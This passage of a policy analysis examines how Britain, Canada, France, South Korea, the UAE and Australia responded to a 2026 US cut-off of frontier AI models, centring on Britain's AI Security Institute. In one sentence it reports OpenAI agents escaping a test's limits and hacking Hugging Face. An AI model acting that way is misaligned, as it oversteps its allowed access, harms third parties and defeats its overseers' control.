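Britain's request for an exemption and Macron's plea at Evian suggest that the shock at least made leaders want to secure access to American models rather than give up on them. Stargardter reports in *At G7, Macron says he expects progress on broadening access* that Macron expected results within weeks.

Other reactions pointed towards building AI at home. Germany's digital minister, Karsten Wildberger, said at VivaTech that this was "no longer an access debate" (Euronews, 2026). Bart Groothuis, a Dutch member of the European Parliament, said that Europe needed its own models or would face "digital colonization". According to the Brookings commentary, the cut-off strengthened ambitions that governments already had.

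Both readings are partly right, because leaders spent diplomatic effort on access and money on domestic AI. A French prime minister can fund French companies without another government's permission, and those companies will be grateful. Access depends on Washington, which had just refused Britain's request for it. The refusal probably made a negotiated deal look less realistic to other governments, even though Britain does not seem to have offered much in return.

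France's €655 million in domestic spending may not buy much security. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* argues that scattered national projects costing a few billion dollars are unlikely to change much, and France is spending well below that. But the result depends on how France spends the money. By Woodward and Rogoyski's cost estimates, it would be more than enough for a real fallback based on open-weight models, but Lecornu spread it across infrastructure, computing power, research, businesses and industry.

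The French civil service assistant runs on Mistral's models and costs less than €1 per official to install. If Washington cut off American models again, civil servants could still use it to draft letters and grant applications, but a French bank that wanted Mythos 5 to find flaws in its software would have no equally good substitute.

Macron tried to combine the two approaches by asking for access and promising more money for French AI in case international cooperation broke down. A credible alternative would give him some leverage, because American companies would have sales to lose. But Mistral's models still trail the American ones, and a second report from Euronews (2026) found European governments divided over how much they would pay to reduce their dependence.

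Leicht favours trading data centres for access, but this idea hardly featured in the public response. Leaders asked for access, warned about the consequences of losing it and promised to spend money at home, but they didn't publicly offer electricity, land or tighter security in return. Macron discussed options with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and may have offered more in private. Any such offer would still have needed Washington's consent, because Anthropic could not have sold him either model that week.

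## Britain from 2023 to 2026: expert advice inside government

Britain failed to get an exemption from the American order of June 2026, but it had its own experts on the models the order covered. Since November 2023 the government has run a testing body, now called the AI Security Institute, which examines frontier models, often before their developers release them. The institute has served three prime ministers, the Conservative Rishi Sunak and then Labour's Keir Starmer and Andy Burnham. Its staff already work for the government, so they don't have to write to politicians they have never met, as ControlAI's staff do.

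### Sunak and the Bletchley summit

Much of Sunak's early advice on AI came from people who built it or invested in it. On 24 May 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic in Downing Street. The following month his government chose Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, to lead a new £100 million taskforce. Hogarth had argued in the *Financial Times* that spring for slowing the race to build superhuman AI. Henry de Zoete advised Sunak on AI in Downing Street, and Matt Clifford, another investor, helped prepare an international summit.

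The group, which the government soon renamed the Frontier AI Taskforce, recruited researchers to test models inside government. Its advisory board included Yoshua Bengio and the head of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, so security officials were involved almost from the start.

The summit took place at Bletchley Park on 1 and 2 November 2023. Twenty-eight countries, including the United States and China, and the EU declared that frontier AI could cause serious and even catastrophic harm. Leading developers agreed to let governments test models before release, and Sunak turned the taskforce into a permanent AI Safety Institute. The committee that vets former ministers' jobs later called him the "driving force" behind the summit, in its *Advice Letter Rishi Sunak Senior Advisor Anthropic PBC*.

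Sunak clearly passes the test of attention, since he hosted a summit on AI, but he gave up little. The taskforce's budget came to about £3.50 per household, and he passed no law that developers might have resented. He also did little about access. Early in 2024, more than two years before the June order, a House of Lords committee complained that his policy had become too focused on a narrow view of safety. It warned that Britain could become strategically dependent on foreign technology companies, and that those companies might capture their regulators, according to SCL, a British society for technology law.

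The institute survived the election of July 2024, in which Sunak lost office. The new government cancelled a supercomputer that he had promised but kept the institute. A small body that already has staff and results is easier to keep than a large project that nobody has built yet. DellaVigna and colleagues found the same inertia in American cities. Surviving a change of party is the hardest of the three parts of the duration test, and little else in British AI policy has done it.

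### Growth and sovereign AI under Starmer

Labour's 2024 manifesto promised "binding regulation on the handful of companies developing the most powerful AI models". Two years later Ritchie, in *Burnham should regulate AI at the model level*, was still urging the party to deliver it. Starmer put growth first. In January 2025 he launched the AI Opportunities Action Plan, which Clifford had written. Its 50 recommendations included more computing power and a new unit for sovereign AI. In a letter to a committee chair, Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, described the plan as a "bold new AI blueprint to accelerate growth" and enclosed the International AI Safety Report, a scientific review of the dangers (Kyle, 2025).

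In February 2025 the government renamed the AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute and told it to concentrate on crime and national security rather than matters such as bias. The change was partly cosmetic. Peter Kyle, the technology secretary, still told Parliament that risks could come "from the models themselves" as well as from people who misuse them, so the institute kept working on loss of control. The new name probably also gave the institute more natural allies in cabinet, because security departments have larger budgets and seldom have to argue that they are needed.

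The sovereign AI unit has £500 million. *Away from the AI superpower arms race, towards trusted minilateral coalitions* (Liu, 2026) describes it as working like a venture capital firm, buying stakes in start-ups and helping them grow. One of its investments is in Isomorphic Labs, a drug discovery company owned by Google's American parent, Alphabet, so some of the money for national control of AI has gone to a foreign-owned company.

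There is a reasonable case for this investment. *Burnham Has a Narrow Window to Shape UK AI Policy* (Cavanaugh and Singer, 2026) argues that strong specialist companies give Britain something to offer the United States and China in return for their AI. A treasury can also sell a stake later, so £500 million of investment costs less than £500 million of spending. But the stakes don't oblige anyone to supply Britain with a frontier model, and the government would still have to use them to negotiate a deal.

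The institute had more immediate influence. It was the only body outside the United States with early access to Anthropic's Mythos models in 2026, according to Cavanaugh and Singer. It found Mythos substantially better at cyberattacks than any model it had tested before (techUK, *Government issues open letter to business leaders outlining AI cyber threats*, 2026). On 15 April, eight days after Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, two ministers warned business leaders that AI could now do hacking work that used to require rare expertise (Kendall and Jarvis, *AI cyber threats*, 2026). An outside group would have struggled to get a warning from ministers that quickly. The warning also cost the government little, because it left companies to pay for their own defences.

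Starmer's attention to AI was uneven. He launched the action plan himself, signed a technology deal with Washington and had his officials lobby the White House in June, but these efforts concerned different problems, and he left most AI policy to one department. The £500 million is a real commitment, though the country gave up little else and the promised regulation never came. His successor kept the fund and the institute, and promoted the AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. That is some evidence of durability, but both prime ministers come from the same party, so it is a weaker test than the change of governing party in 2024.

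### What a permanent institute can offer

The institute's main advantage is that it can produce its own evidence. A campaigner trying to show that a model is dangerous usually has to quote a company, a scientist or somebody else's test. The institute can test the model itself, and can run another test if a minister doubts the result or wants to know whether it applies to hospitals. *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act* (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026) reports that the institute has found dozens of vulnerabilities by testing models before release. The institute also has no product to sell, so ministers have less reason to discount its findings.

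Official standing also gives a warning more weight. A prime minister can ignore a campaigner's letter without much risk, but a written warning from the government's own experts may resurface in an inquiry after something goes wrong. It also protects a leader who acts on it from being accused of listening to alarmists. Burnham could read such a warning aloud to senior MPs, which he could hardly have done with a pamphlet from ControlAI.

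An institute also provides continuity, because it can keep its records, test methods and some of its people when leaders and ministers leave. De Zoete, who advised Sunak in Downing Street, was the institute's director when it wrote to Burnham in November 2026. A new prime minister who knew little about AI did not have to find experts from scratch.

ABC News' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that the institute's American counterpart gets about $10 million a year, an eighth of the institute's own budget. That puts the institute's budget at about $80 million a year, which is eight times the total funding in the Astralis Foundation's call for work on middle powers but still far less than any of the proposals for securing access would cost.

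The institute may also have gained defenders of the kind Pierson describes. Cavanaugh and Singer write that an industry employing more than 12,500 people to test and check AI has grown up around the institute. They probably give it too much credit, since the figure comes from a government report published when the institute was only a year old. Luke Cavanaugh, who co-wrote both favourable assessments, is a fellow at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a think tank he counts as part of the cluster around the institute.

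Other governments have copied the idea, and Cavanaugh and Camilleri count similar bodies in ten countries, including France and Japan. None of them got early access to Mythos. Having a testing body doesn't seem to be enough, and the British one may have its privileges because it started early, is large and is useful to the companies whose models it tests.

An institute inside government can also warn a prime minister of a danger, but it is less free than a campaign to complain publicly if the prime minister ignores the warning. Parliament has found the institute hard to question too. Liam Byrne, the Labour MP who chairs the Commons business committee, asked for a meeting in July 2026 and had no confirmation until September, when the institute proposed a date in the party conference recess. In *Business and Trade Committee meeting* (Byrne, 2026), he told de Zoete that this was not how public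 institutions should treat Parliament.

### Parliament's warning

In July some OpenAI agents escaped the limits of a test and hacked Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. On 4 September Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons Science, Innovation and Technology Committee, asked Narayan whether the companies' voluntary commitments were still enough (*AI safety and ARIA governance*, 2026). She also objected that Clifford had taken a lobbying role at Anthropic while still chairing ARIA, a public research funder.

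Five days later, an Anthropic researcher, Jacob Coxon, resigned with a warning about human extinction, and public attention to AI risk surged (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *Anthropic Researcher’s Resignation Propels AI Risk into the Public Eye*). Asked about AI in the Commons, Burnham said that giving Narayan a seat at the cabinet table had "lifted the level of the conversation" in government (AJ Bell, *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*). The joint committee on human rights called for an AI safety law and a new regulator to enforce it (Woollacott, 2026, *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law*).

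Byrne's committee, by now the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, opened its own inquiry on 13 October. It heard former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic explain why they had left, then immediately put their evidence to representatives of four AI companies. The institute gave evidence the same day, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). Four weeks later the committee, whose members come from three parties, agreed its report, *Guardrails for growth* (2026), which it published on 18 November.

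The committee admired the institute but thought Britain relied on it to do a job it had no power to do. The institute is not a regulator, and voluntary cooperation does not guarantee that it will see a model before release or that anyone will act if it disagrees with a company about safety. The committee listed ten gaps in the country's rules, including the lack of legal power to obtain models for testing or stop a company from deploying one. It wanted an international convention on AI safety and new laws, including a duty on developers to prevent harm.

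### Four days in November

Twelve days after the report, Burnham made AI the main announcement of his first appearance before the Liaison Committee, which consists of the chairs of the Commons select committees. The events just before it matter for judging what persuaded him:

- On Friday 27 November, attackers hit the systems of the Department for Work and Pensions (DWP), which pays state pensions and benefits. Officials took services offline as a precaution.
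- On Saturday, Burnham spoke to Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind about the pace of progress in their laboratories.
- On Sunday, the institute sent him its letter.
- On Monday, he quoted the letter to the committee, and his office published it.

De Zoete and Nate Burnikell, the institute's research director, signed the *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (2026). They told Burnham that AI companies were using AI to build their next models, which seemed to be speeding up development. They thought AI might advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". They also reported that existing safety methods had "significant limitations" and that there was no reliable evidence they would be adequate for much more capable systems (The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace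 human control, calls for global action* (2026)).

Some of the letter's evidence came from the companies rather than the institute's tests. Faisal (2026) relays one example in *UK Warns AI Is Outpacing Human Oversight*: OpenAI valued its research agents' work in September at roughly twice what it paid its human researchers, excluding shares. The institute can measure how well a finished model hacks a network, but it depends on developers to tell it how far they have automated their own research.

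Burnham quoted the letter's caveat in full, but went a little further than his advisers when he told the committee that the prospect of AI improving itself without people "has come a lot closer in recent months". The Straits Times attributed those words to the institute, but in the Liaison Committee's *Oral evidence* (2026) they come after his quotation ends. He also said that the world was at a "tipping point". Vivalt and Coville's findings suggest that advisers may pass on evidence with too much confidence. In this case the advisers wrote carefully, and some of their doubt was lost later, in the prime minister's remarks and the press coverage.

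He then set out four principles for an international agreement. People must be able to tell when AI is going wrong and intervene. Developers must be open about risks and report incidents quickly. Independent experts must be able to check how developers manage the risks, perhaps from inside their laboratories. And AI should be a force for good that stays out of the hands of bad actors. Burnham wants the G20 to agree these as a "Manchester Compact" at the summit he will host in November 2027.

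At home, he announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair (Prime Minister's Office, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, 2026). He presented it as a way to seize AI's opportunities and manage its risks. It may matter more for access than anything else he announced, because a committee chaired by the prime minister can settle what each department must give up for an access deal.

### What moved Burnham

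Burnham acted the day after the institute warned him, but he had probably been getting similar advice for some time. Governments rarely design a Cabinet committee and a plan for a G20 agreement overnight. He told the MPs that he had taken "considerable advice" before speaking, and he had promised in September to put AI at the top of the G20 agenda. The institute's letter looks like the public version of that earlier advice. It may also have served one of the purposes that Haas describes, by supporting a decision he had already made.

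The attack on the DWP is a strong rival explanation. It disrupted a service that millions of people use, and investigators quickly suspected that the attackers had used AI tools. Burnham also said that organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. He would still have had to say something about AI that Monday even if he had never heard of the institute. Two days later, Narayan was advising people to open a second bank account in case of further attacks (Barker, 2026, *What can Andy Burnham actually do about AI risks?*).

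But the two explanations predict different responses, and Burnham's announcement contained both. He ordered an investigation into the attack, a review of its lessons and a check of every department's cyber defences. Any government would probably have done much the same after a serious attack. The four principles, however, deal mainly with developers losing control of their own systems, which has little to do with criminals or hostile states breaking into a benefits office. The attack cannot explain the September promise either. It seems more likely that the attack made the speech more urgent than that it supplied the content.

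That content could have come from several sources. *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham* (Byrne, 2026) includes a transcript in which the prime minister credits the institute, other leaders and the AI companies, some of which had told him that "intervention is needed". Byrne pointed out that the principles echoed his committee's report. Another committee member in the room was Alex Sobel, the MP behind ControlAI's amendment and the bill to ban superintelligence. Because so many people were giving similar advice at once, nobody can measure how much credit the institute deserves.

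Burnham said it was "unbelievable" how quickly AI had grown in importance since he took office in July. The institute had been testing models for almost three years by then, but its knowledge alone had not put AI at the centre of a prime minister's agenda. Events did that, and the institute was ready when they happened, as Kingdon's theory implies it should have been.

### Who lets the testers in

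The institute depends on the companies it examines. Rowe's *MPs on AI* reports a Commons committee's 2024 finding that, even in its first months, the institute could not get some developers' models for testing, despite what those developers had agreed at Bletchley. The committee wanted the next government to name the developers that had refused.

OpenAI and Anthropic launched new models on 22 September 2026, and *Politico* reported that the White House had asked both companies to keep them from the institute until American agencies had finished their own reviews. *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* (Kelly, 2026) quotes a senior American official, whose explanation began "they're American companies". Cavanaugh and Camilleri say the institute got its access back after 17 days. By then it had lost its head start, which is most of the value of testing a model before release.

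The companies and the US government that decide whether Britain can use a frontier model also decide whether its experts can examine one. If relations with Washington broke down, ministers could lose both the best models and their best source of information about them.

The law that Byrne's committee wants would only partly solve this. Making testing a condition of selling a model in Britain would deal with a reluctant company that valued the British market. But if Washington told an American company not to hand over its model, the company would probably obey its own government rather than Britain's. The law could also make frontier models harder to buy in Britain.

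The institute depends on the companies' goodwill, which gives it a reason to be tactful about them and may affect its advice, although its letter to Burnham was blunt. Several of its early patrons have since joined such companies, including Sunak and Clifford, who both took roles at Anthropic. A minister who remembers that the two helped create Britain's policy may wonder how independent the field is.

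### Principles before laws

Burnham's announcement included no AI bill. Byrne had asked about regulation in September, and Narayan (2026) had replied that the government was keeping "the full range of potential interventions under consideration". Ten weeks later, most of what the committee wanted had become an aim of international talks.

| Gap that the committee identified | Closest measure in Burnham's announcement |
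|---|---|
| No legal power to obtain models for testing | An offer to evaluate companies' models, which they can refuse |
| No independent check on safety claims | A principle for the Manchester Compact |
| No duty to report AI incidents | A principle for the compact, plus a cyber security bill that requires reports of serious attacks within 24 hours |
| No power to restrict or halt a model | A principle that people can "step in" |
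| Weak liability and protection for whistleblowers | None |

A government can defend this order. Most frontier developers are beyond the reach of British law, and strict national rules might achieve less than an agreement that included the United States. But President Trump wrote in September that the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. If he keeps to that view, the compact will either leave out the United States, where most frontier models come from, or commit its members to very little.

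Burnham passes the attention test more clearly than either of his predecessors since Bletchley did at their best, but his attention is on controlling AI, and access to it is a side issue. The Budget added £500 million for cyber defence, frontier AI testing, and the protection of schools, hospitals and councils, on top of £200 million from the last spending review. The new money amounts to about £17 per household, and ministers had committed it before the letter arrived. None of the spending buys guaranteed access to a model. His largest sacrifice may turn out to be diplomatic, because pressing Washington to accept limits on AI leaves him with less goodwill for requesting exemptions.

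It is far too early to judge how long this will last. Burnham has been in office for four months, and the G20 presidency will keep AI on his calendar until the end of 2027 whether or not he stays interested. After that, a successor could stop convening the Cabinet committee without asking Parliament. The institute has no statute to protect it either. It has lasted because each new government found it useful, and it will stay useful only while the companies and Washington keep allowing it access to the companies' models.

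## Canada, France, South Korea, the United Arab Emirates and Australia compared

Few other governments have a standing adviser on AI as well placed as Britain's institute. In Canada, France, South Korea, the UAE and Australia, AI came to the head of government's attention in other ways. Four questions help compare these countries: what brought AI to the leader's attention, who was in charge of it, what the state paid or conceded, and what survived a change of minister or government.

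### Canada: famous researchers, then a trade war

Canada has probably had better AI scientists than any other middle power. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Canada's AI Playbook* credits Geoffrey Hinton and his colleagues in Toronto with showing that deep learning worked, and Yoshua Bengio's group in Montreal with advances that later language models relied on. In 2017 Justin Trudeau's government produced the world's first national AI strategy. It spent C$125 million, mainly on research posts and on institutes in Montreal, Toronto and Edmonton, which is roughly what scientists ask governments for. American companies then bought Canadian start-ups and hired Canadian-trained researchers, so Canada would have to buy from them a technology it had helped to invent.

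Trudeau's government introduced the Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in 2022 but left for later which systems it would cover. ChatGPT appeared a few months afterwards, and ministers tried to extend the bill to general-purpose models. Critics called the bill vague and complained that the government had hardly consulted anyone. It died in January 2025, when Trudeau prorogued Parliament.

His government's 2024 commitment of C$2 billion to computing power, including C$240 million for the Canadian developer Cohere, survived his departure two months after the bill died. Pierson's theory would predict this, because companies and laboratories were waiting for the money, while nobody had yet built anything that depended on the bill. The commitment faced a fairly easy test, though, since the new prime minister, Mark Carney, came from the same party.

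In May 2025 Prime Minister Mark Carney appointed Canada's first AI minister, the former broadcaster Evan Solomon. Having a dedicated minister signals to the public that AI matters, but Solomon doesn't control the budget, electricity or relations with Washington. The government's June 2026 strategy, AI for All, didn't settle who was in charge either. The Council on Foreign Relations reports criticism that the strategy makes nobody responsible for coordinating national security across its six parts.

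Carney seems to have come to AI through trade. At the World Economic Forum in Davos on 20 January 2026, he warned middle powers that if they were not "at the table", they would be "on the menu" (Newman, 2026, *The table Carney wants a seat at?*). AI was a small part of the speech, which was mainly about great powers using economic ties as weapons. Carney wanted countries to work together in shifting groups so that they would not be "forced to choose between hegemons and hyperscalers". Hyperscalers are the companies that run the largest data centres. Canada's trade war with the United States had much more to do with his position than any forecast of AI progress. Campaigners such as ControlAI were briefing Canadian lawmakers by then, but about a different danger.

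A leader who comes to AI this way mainly wants fewer American suppliers. David Lametti, Canada's ambassador to the United Nations and a former justice minister, told the Council on Foreign Relations that Canada did not "want to be reliant on hyperscalers that are south of the border." This concern is a reason to build computing capacity at home, but only an indirect reason to pay for the best models, most of which are American.

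On 29 October Carney himself made an announcement on digital sovereignty at Mila, the AI institute in Montreal. He clearly passes the attention test, but the cost test is harder to judge. Nearly four weeks after the announcement, the Council on Foreign Relations still measured federal spending on computing by the C$2 billion from Trudeau's time. That is about C$48 per Canadian, while Meta is putting C$13 billion into a single data centre in Alberta. A foreign government would find it harder to restrict computers that Canada owns, but they will be fewer and probably more expensive than rented ones, and the same money could have helped Canadian firms adopt AI.

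Newman objects to Carney's whole doctrine because, she argues, he assumes that states are the main players when companies have already taken that role. Her evidence includes Nvidia's market value, which is just below Germany's annual GDP. That is weak evidence of power, because it compares what a company is worth with what a country produces in a year. States can also still force companies to act, as when one government department made Anthropic withdraw its best models in an evening in June 2026. Still, Canada has to negotiate with both governments and companies, because neither Ottawa nor Washington decides where Meta builds.

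### France: one president, many prime ministers

Emmanuel Macron backed AI without a trade war to prompt him. In March 2018, after a report by the mathematician and MP Cédric Villani, he promised €1.5 billion of public money for AI by the end of his first term. He saw AI as a way to keep French engineers in France and attract investors, and still does. In 2023 three French researchers left Google DeepMind and Meta to found Mistral AI, which gave him a company to champion.

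Macron also used summits to raise money. When he hosted the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, he announced €109 billion of investment in French AI, nearly all of it from companies and foreign funds. The UAE was to finance one of the largest sites. The French state mainly offered land, quick permits and nuclear electricity.

France has had a series of junior ministers for digital affairs, but Macron has kept control of AI policy himself. Between January 2024 and September 2025 he appointed four prime ministers, and parliament voted two of them out. AI policy continued throughout, partly because Macron was still in office and partly because much of the money came from France 2030, a multi-year investment programme begun in 2021. The programme could continue even if a government fell over its annual budget. Sébastien Lecornu drew on it for the €655 million he promised after the American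 cut-off.

France therefore passes the duration test for changes of ministers and cabinets, but it has not yet faced the harder test of a change of president. Macron cannot stand again in 2027. Bruno Retailleau, one of the candidates to succeed him, has called the cut-off a wake-up call, so concern about dependence extends beyond Macron's own party. However, voicing concern does not commit a candidate to act, and a new president may want to be remembered for a different project.

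France's concessions were partly regulatory. In late 2023 it joined Germany and Italy in trying to soften the EU's planned rules for general-purpose models, which would have applied to Mistral. Cédric O, a former French digital minister, was advising the company by then. The concession did nothing to secure American models, and it is the behaviour Leicht warns about in governments with a national developer.

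Chatham House points out that Mistral criticises the "religious" obsession with artificial general intelligence while promoting itself as a frontier developer. France's strategy concentrates on a few fields with direct benefits, such as healthcare. A president who has told voters for years that France has its own national AI champion will find it awkward to ask them to pay for an American one.

### South Korea: a lost game of Go

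In March 2016 AlphaGo, a program built by Google's DeepMind, beat Lee Sedol at Go by four games to one in Seoul. Lee was a national hero and one of the world's best players, and much of the country was watching. Two days after the last game, President Park Geun-hye's government announced about 1 trillion won ($860 million) for AI over five years. Park said Koreans were lucky to have learned how important AI was before it was too late.

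The demonstration was persuasive because ministers, voters and treasury officials all saw it at the same moment, and nobody had to trust a forecast. Koreans learned from it that AI had become better than people at something they valued, whereas the June 2026 order showed allied leaders that Washington could cut off their access to AI.

South Korean governments of both parties kept pursuing AI, although Downs would have predicted that interest would fade once people saw the cost. The political circumstances were also bad, because parliament impeached Park that December and the Constitutional Court removed her the following spring. Her successor, Moon Jae-in, from the rival party, published a national AI strategy in 2019. The conservative Yoon Suk-yeol then set up a national AI committee and chaired it himself. Parliament passed a framework law on AI in December 2024, less than two weeks after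 impeaching Yoon. Lee Jae-myung succeeded him in June 2025, returning Moon's party to power. According to Chatham House, South Korea announced a $75 billion investment in sovereign AI that month, along with a new AI policy unit and a presidential secretary for AI.

South Korea's governing party has changed three times since AlphaGo, but every president has continued to support AI. That support has lasted longer than in any of the other four countries, though it has been uneven, and Yoon's government cut the state's overall research budget in 2024. South Korea had industries that gained from AI whichever party was in power. Samsung and SK Hynix make memory chips for AI, and Naver, the leading search company, builds models. These firms already existed before the AI policy and could defend it.

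Lee's promised $75 billion would take eleven years to reach at the level of the enlarged 2026 AI budget, so the promise depends on money from private companies or much larger budgets later. The yearly budget is better evidence of buy-in because parliament voted for it.

It is less clear that South Korea's spending buys access to frontier AI. Chatham House reports that the country's lead strategist wants "full-stack" sovereignty over AI and freedom from the "neo-imperialism" of the race between the United States and China, but officials elsewhere told Project Liberty Institute that full-stack sovereignty was out of reach. The United States Studies Centre's *Australia shouldn't try to build its own frontier AI* lists South Korea, France and the UAE among the countries that have invested billions in domestic AI without producing a model to match the leading American or Chinese ones. South Korea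 has shown that a democracy can keep paying for an AI industry for ten years, but it is unclear whether Koreans would have paid as willingly for good relations with a foreign supplier.

### The United Arab Emirates: a deal without a vote

The UAE appointed the world's first minister for AI, the 27-year-old Omar Al Olama, in October 2017. Its rulers wanted an economy that could outlast oil, and they thought AI might be part of it. Al Olama has been the public face of the policy, but Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed did the hard bargaining. Tahnoon is the president's brother, the national security adviser and the chairman of G42, the country's main AI company. He could make offers alone that would require several ministries and a company to agree in the other four countries.

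Under American pressure, G42 first had to give up its Chinese partners, removing Huawei equipment and selling its stakes in Chinese companies. Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024. The Biden administration nevertheless put the UAE in the middle tier of its chip rule. On 15 May 2025, two days after his administration said it would scrap the rule, President Trump was in Abu Dhabi to announce a five-gigawatt AI campus. Press reports put the planned supply at up to 500,000 of Nvidia's best chips a year, about a fifth for G42 and the rest for American companies operating there.

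In return, the UAE promised tighter controls on where the chips could go, and agreed to fund data centres in the US at least as large as those in the UAE. Chatham House puts the UAE's commitment to AI infrastructure at $200 billion, which is about $18,000 for each of its roughly 11 million residents, or more than a third of annual GDP. Some of this is investment that may earn a return, so it isn't comparable with a budget line, but no elected finance minister could promise anything similar.

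OpenAI chose the UAE for the first foreign site of Stargate, its data-centre programme. The country had cheap electricity, ample capital and a willingness to align itself with one side. Scientific talent does not explain its success, as it ranked 20th in the 2024 index of AI capacity that Chatham House reproduces, well behind France (5th), South Korea (6th) and Canada (8th).

Even this did not give the UAE secure access. American officials took until November 2025 to approve the first large shipments of chips to G42. The order of June 2026 made no exception for countries that host American data centres, and the first organisations to get GPT-5.6 later that month were American, according to the United States Studies Centre. Leicht's more sober second view of the deal, that the UAE could ask for little beyond chips, looks right.

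Democracies can still learn from the terms of the UAE's deal with the United States. The US government wanted distance from China, secure buildings and investment in the United States, and it will probably ask other countries for similar commitments. Democracies can learn much less about winning approval for such a deal at home, because the UAE's win-set, in Putnam's sense, is whatever the ruling family will accept. No opposition party could promise to cancel the campus, and residents had no local election in which to object to it. The policy has lasted since 2017, but it has never faced a change of government because the same family has ruled throughout.

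By Putnam's logic, this freedom also weakened the UAE in negotiations, because Sheikh Tahnoon could not credibly tell the Americans that a parliament would reject their terms.

### Australia: from dropped guardrails to a prime minister's office

Australia shows what can happen to a policy that depends on one minister. As industry minister, Ed Husic was preparing a separate law to impose mandatory guardrails on high-risk AI. He lost his job in a factional deal after the May 2025 election, and by the end of the year the government had dropped his proposal. The National AI Plan of December 2025 relied instead on voluntary guidance and small changes to existing laws, according to Baker McKenzie's *Australia charts a new course on AI regulation and policy* (2026). Husic later told Australia's ABC News (2026) that the government had "blinked in the face of Donald Trump". He is not a neutral witness,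 but the timing fits his account.

Seven months later, on 15 July 2026, Prime Minister Albanese took over AI policy. In *AI in Australia's interests*, a speech at the University of Sydney, he announced mandatory national standards and an Office of AI in his own department. The office is meant to coordinate the work of the ten ministers he listed as already responsible for some part of the subject, from energy and copyright to schools and defence. It is also meant to "unlock AI training in Australia", according to the Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Office of AI* page.

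In April, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, met the treasurer, Jim Chalmers, to discuss building data centres, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Anthropic Pushes Australia to Ease Copyright Rules as Investment Plans Grow* (2026). In June the American order cut Australians off along with everyone else. By July Anthropic was tying an investment of $21.6 billion, presumably in Australian dollars, to certainty about copyright (Australasian Lawyer's *Anthropic ties $21.6bn Australian investment to copyright certainty* (2026)). Albanese did not mention the June order in his speech, but he said that a country that always depends on others will always be vulnerable. He talked more about Australia's ban on social media for under-16s, which had persuaded him that a middle-sized country could set rules for American technology companies and have other countries copy them.

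He reasoned that because AI needs land and electricity, which Australia has, "we can set the terms". Under those terms, the next generation of large data centres would have to pay for new power supplies and their full share of grid connections, and put at least as much energy into the grid as they took out. Companies could not train AI on Australian books, music or journalism unless the artist controlled the work's use and price. "Anything less, is theft," he said. His government hopes to bring the legislation to Parliament early in 2027.

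### The case for managed dependence

Researchers in Sydney had been making a related argument about access. The United States Studies Centre's *Sovereignty through managed dependence* accepts that Australia will rely on American frontier models and asks how to make this safer. It recommends that the government:

- finish a technology agreement with the United States;
- agree terms of access with the American laboratories;
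- make data centres in Australia conditional on access.

In its shorter article from July, the centre opposes Australia building a frontier model because training one is likely to cost more than $1 billion by 2027 and Australia has few advantages. The centre could have made a stronger case, since that figure covers only training and Leicht puts the cost of a lasting place at the frontier at $500 billion. It accepts that cheaper models are useful, but thinks that finding malicious software or supporting troops requires the best models available, with as little delay as possible. Australia had already waited two months for Mythos Preview.

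The United States Studies Centre therefore wants Canberra to ask Washington for priority access for trusted allies, or for a tiered system that gives vetted agencies the strongest models. Independent experts, possibly with help from Australia's AI Safety Institute, would examine any claim that someone had bypassed a model's safeguards, so that Washington would block models only on good evidence. The centre also suggests telling the Americans that hoarding models makes allies doubt the United States as a security partner.

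Much of this depends on Washington wanting a predictable system. The article quotes Dean Ball, a former adviser on Trump's AI strategy, who expects American licensing of models to be "informal, with no consistent rules". If Ball is right, Australia could negotiate priority access to American models and then find that the agreement no longer held.

*To maintain access to frontier AI, decide where independence matters most*, published on the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's website, *The Strategist*, argues that for the most critical systems "reliance on negotiated access is a risk, not a strategy". *Not at the frontier, but at least Australian*, also in *The Strategist*, proposes instead that Australia treat computing power as critical infrastructure, make foreign companies reserve some of their local capacity for Australian use, and build a model that it owns and runs itself.

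Both sides cite France. The second *Strategist* article says France saw its dependence and "built its way out", while the United States Studies Centre counts it among the countries that spent billions without matching the best models. Both are partly right, because Mistral's models are a usable fallback but can't replace Mythos 5. The underlying disagreement is over how much of Australia's needs a weaker model could meet.

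### What Canberra has adopted

Australian officials have moved quite close to managed dependence, although they describe it differently. At a parliamentary hearing on 18 September, a senior official in the prime minister's department said the government wanted "access and influence" with companies that trained their models in Australia. Abigail Bradshaw, head of the Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the electronic intelligence agency, called access to frontier models "a matter of urgency". She said her agency already had the most advanced ones, but only over a digital connection to the United States (Information Age's *'Matter of urgency'* (2026)).

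Bradshaw wanted models hosted in Australia for resilience. Local hosting would help if someone damaged an undersea cable, but it would not protect against an order like the one in June. The defence department's chief AI officer, Chris Crozier, told the same hearing that the armed forces could not rely on technology "where someone can have a bad day and turn it off". An American model in a Sydney data centre would not meet that standard unless Australia also held the weights and the legal right to keep running them.

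Progress on the three recommendations is uneven. Australia signed an American-led agreement on AI supply chains in mid-November, which is a step towards the first recommendation.

The Australian Signals Directorate negotiated access to Mythos to check software for weaknesses, according to The Strategist's *As Trump restricts frontier AI, Australia needs options*. This access covers only that agency, not hospitals, banks or ordinary firms.

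The third recommendation has got furthest in Parliament. In October a committee with a co-chair from each main party advised Albanese that security agencies should get early access to new models as a condition of letting companies train them in Australia (Xinhua's *Australian inquiry calls for independent safety checks of AI companies* (2026)). Its final report in November also backed frontier training and reserving computing capacity for domestic use (Telecompaper's *Australian AI committee backs data centre investment and local compute*). None of the report's more than 40 recommendations is law yet (Dynamic Business' *Parliament wants Australia to go its own way on AI*).

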